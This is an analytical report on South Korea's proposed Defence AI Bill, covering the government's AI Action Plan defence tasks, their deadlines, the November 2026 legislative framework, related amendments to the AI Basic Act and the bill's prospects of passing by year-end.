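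The government committed to a defence AI law in February 2026, in the AI Action Plan of the National AI Strategy Committee. The plan contains 99 tasks and 326 recommendations to ministries, 23 of which fall to the defence ministry. The plan's defence chapter consists of tasks 74 to 80. Under Task 74, the ministry was to introduce a "Defence AI Act" by the end of June.

The ministry seems to have adopted the lawmakers' bill instead of writing its own. No separate government bill was found, and in October the ministry referred to the bill filed in January. This saves time, because a government bill must go through consultation with other ministries, a public notice period that normally lasts 40 days, a legal review and a cabinet meeting. But the consultation also forces other ministries to state their objections early, while with a lawmakers' bill they may emerge only in committee.

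Task 74 also calls for a defence AI committee with the power to deliberate and decide on policies and projects, along with an advisory committee and a chief AI officer. The aim is to stop different parts of the forces from running duplicate projects. The plan treats all three as part of the ministry's own management. If the sponsors have the same body in mind for the committee proposed in the bill, it will sit inside the ministry rather than above the ministries.

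The plan then lists measures that the ministry should base on the new law and start by the end of December 2026. The ministry should divide responsibilities clearly between research and operating units, standardise how the forces collect, share and check data, create a process for evaluating and certifying AI models, and begin joint experiments with companies. This timetable was never realistic if the measures depended on the law. A bill introduced in June would have had to pass and take effect within six months, whereas the AI Basic Act came into force a year after promulgation. The ministry can probably start most of the work by directive.

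The other six tasks have deadlines that run to 2030:

| Task | Main demands on the ministry | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 75. Procurement | One system for buying AI, covering both weapons and support systems | Mid-2026 |
| | Updates to AI in weapons at least every six months | 2030 |
| 76. Data and cloud | Rules for classifying military data | Mid-2026 |
| | AI data centres for military use only | End of 2030 |
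| 77. Training | AI master's degrees for officers and sergeants during their service | Start by mid-2027 |
| 78. Security | A security plan and regular mock attacks on AI systems | End of 2026 |
| 79. Adoption | A defence foundation model, a large model that developers can adapt to many tasks | End of 2027 |
| | AI systems for combat | End of 2030 |
| 80. Exports | New contract rules for defence AI | End of 2026 |
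| | A place among the world's top four arms exporters | 2030 |

Task 75 is the most far-reaching of these. According to the plan, the forces have no procurement system designed for software and take 10 to 20 years to acquire a weapon, while AI technology changes every 6 to 12 months. By 2030 the ministry is supposed to update the AI in weapons at least twice a year and the AI in support systems every quarter. At that pace, the ministry would soon have to decide which updates need a full test and a new legal review.

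Task 79 addresses part of this problem. The ministry must set up a process to test and certify the defence foundation model, and a way to return quickly to an earlier version when the model makes errors. For example, if a unit's launcher-recognition software started to flag fuel tankers after an update, the unit could go back to the previous version the same day. By the end of 2027, the ministry must also have a method for assessing the security and reliability of all defence AI.

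However, none of the recommendations in the defence chapter mentions human judgement or control over the use of force. The chapter's introduction promises to ensure the safety and accountability of military AI through stronger AI security. Security measures can stop an enemy from corrupting a model, but they do not determine which officer must approve a strike or answer for a wrong one. The Assembly would have to look beyond the plan to settle those questions in law.

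The plan's deadlines are also unreliable. The ministry was supposed to open its sites for developing AI with companies by the end of June, but it opened the first one on 12 October.

### Government support in September and October

오 reports that on 2 September the ministry presented a defence AI law as part of its sovereign AI programme. Six days later, 박 reports, the National AI Strategy Committee promised to support early enactment. But the Strategy Committee has no vote in the Assembly and cannot put a bill on the National Defense Committee's agenda.

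The defence minister, Kang Shin-chul, presented the ministry's report of 7 October directly to the lawmakers who have to examine the bill. The presentation came at the start of the annual inspection, when Assembly committees question ministries about their work. The ministry set a date, the end of 2026, whereas the Strategy Committee had asked only for speed.

The ministry was also promoting other laws. The same report covered a special law on nuclear-powered submarines, which the cabinet had approved on 29 September, and an amendment that would give soldiers a legal basis for refusing unlawful orders. The ministry presented the amendment as a response to the martial law of December 2024, but it could also matter for AI. An officer ordered to attack a target selected by software would have firmer grounds to refuse if they could see that the target was plainly civilian. The amendment would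 help much less if the screen showed only a score and coordinates, because the officer would have little basis for judging whether the target was civilian.

### The legislative principles of 6 November

The government's general policy on AI laws moved in the bill's favour a month later. On 6 November the National AI Strategy Committee held its first full meeting since the Action Plan, 조벼리 notes, and adopted a framework for future legislation because so many AI bills were being introduced. 김 (2026) reports in *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정* that members of the current Assembly and the government had introduced 477 bills that mention AI in about 29 months. The previous Assembly received 170 in four years, so the monthly rate has risen almost fivefold.

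Under the framework, ministries should address problems by amending the AI Basic Act, other existing laws or the rules made under them, and avoid new stand-alone laws where they can. For defence and national security, however, the government will first consider a separate law, because the AI Basic Act does not apply to them. The framework also allows separate laws where industry needs rules quickly, as with AI data centres.

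The Defence AI Bill is a stand-alone bill, so under the general rule the government would have had to ask why the Assembly could not amend the AI Basic Act or the procurement laws instead. The exception removes that objection. 박 reports that filling the gap became one of the four basic directions of government policy on AI legislation, nearly two years after Yoo Sang-im spoke of a separate defence law.

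The framework does not specify which law should fill the gap. 김 mentions no particular defence bill, and the promise is only to consider a separate law first, not to pass one. The government could support the lawmakers' text, ask the committee to rewrite it or propose another.

The bill may also leave out national security work outside the armed forces. Its published outline concerns defence AI, and the National Intelligence Service is not part of the defence ministry. Unless the bill's definitions are broader than the outline suggests, the agency's systems would remain outside both the new law and the AI Basic Act, even if the Assembly passed the bill unchanged. That would only partly answer Kim Yong-min's 2024 question about the tracking of lawmakers' locations.

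The rules for companies could also cause a dispute. The framework says that the government should clarify existing standards for businesses before it adds new duties. A supplier could cite this against a duty to test each update or let military inspectors examine its training data. Supporters could reply that the framework also calls for quick legislation when the misuse of AI endangers lives or basic rights and existing law cannot deal with it. But a launcher-recognition system could mistake a lorry for a target without anyone having misused it. It is not clear that either principle was written with weapons in mind.

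Some of the amendments to the AI Basic Act that 안 describes deal with closely related subjects. In July, Chae Hyun-il of the Democratic Party and 11 other lawmakers proposed that public bodies carry out a security review before using AI. On 3 August, a group of ten lawmakers led by Kim Sung-won of the People Power Party proposed letting the state designate and manage AI models that could seriously endanger national security or public safety. If the defence exclusion stays as it is, neither proposal would apply to a command system that the army uses only for defence, though Kim's could still apply to a general-purpose model that a company sells to both civilians and the army. The two amendments would therefore complement a defence law but not replace it.

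### Objections and the year-end deadline

We found no public objection to the bill from a ministry, a political party or the committee's staff. This is encouraging for the sponsors, but ministries often state their reservations in the opinions that committee staff collect for the review report. The science ministry or the intelligence service could have concerns that have not reached the press.

No source explains why a bill with sponsors from both main parties and the government's support has taken so long. The political calendar probably accounts for some of the delay. Local elections took place on 3 June, and committee members' two-year terms ended around the same time, halfway through the Assembly's term. The defence ministry also changed ministers between May and October. The annual inspection and the budget take up much of lawmakers' time in the autumn.

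The regular session was due to end on 9 December, but the Assembly often calls an extraordinary session afterwards, as it did in 2024, when it passed the AI Basic Act. That act took 30 days to go from committee approval to the final vote. At the same pace, the Defence AI Bill would have needed the National Defense Committee's approval by 1 December to pass in 2026.

The Assembly can move faster, since its rules require a wait of only five days before the Legislation and Judiciary Committee takes up a bill and one day between that committee's report and the vote in the full chamber. The committees can shorten these periods in urgent cases. The ministry's target was therefore still possible in early December, but it looked unlikely with no known hearing or subcommittee session. If the Assembly misses the target, the bill will remain pending in 2027, and the ministry will have to carry out the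 Action Plan's year-end tasks under its existing powers.
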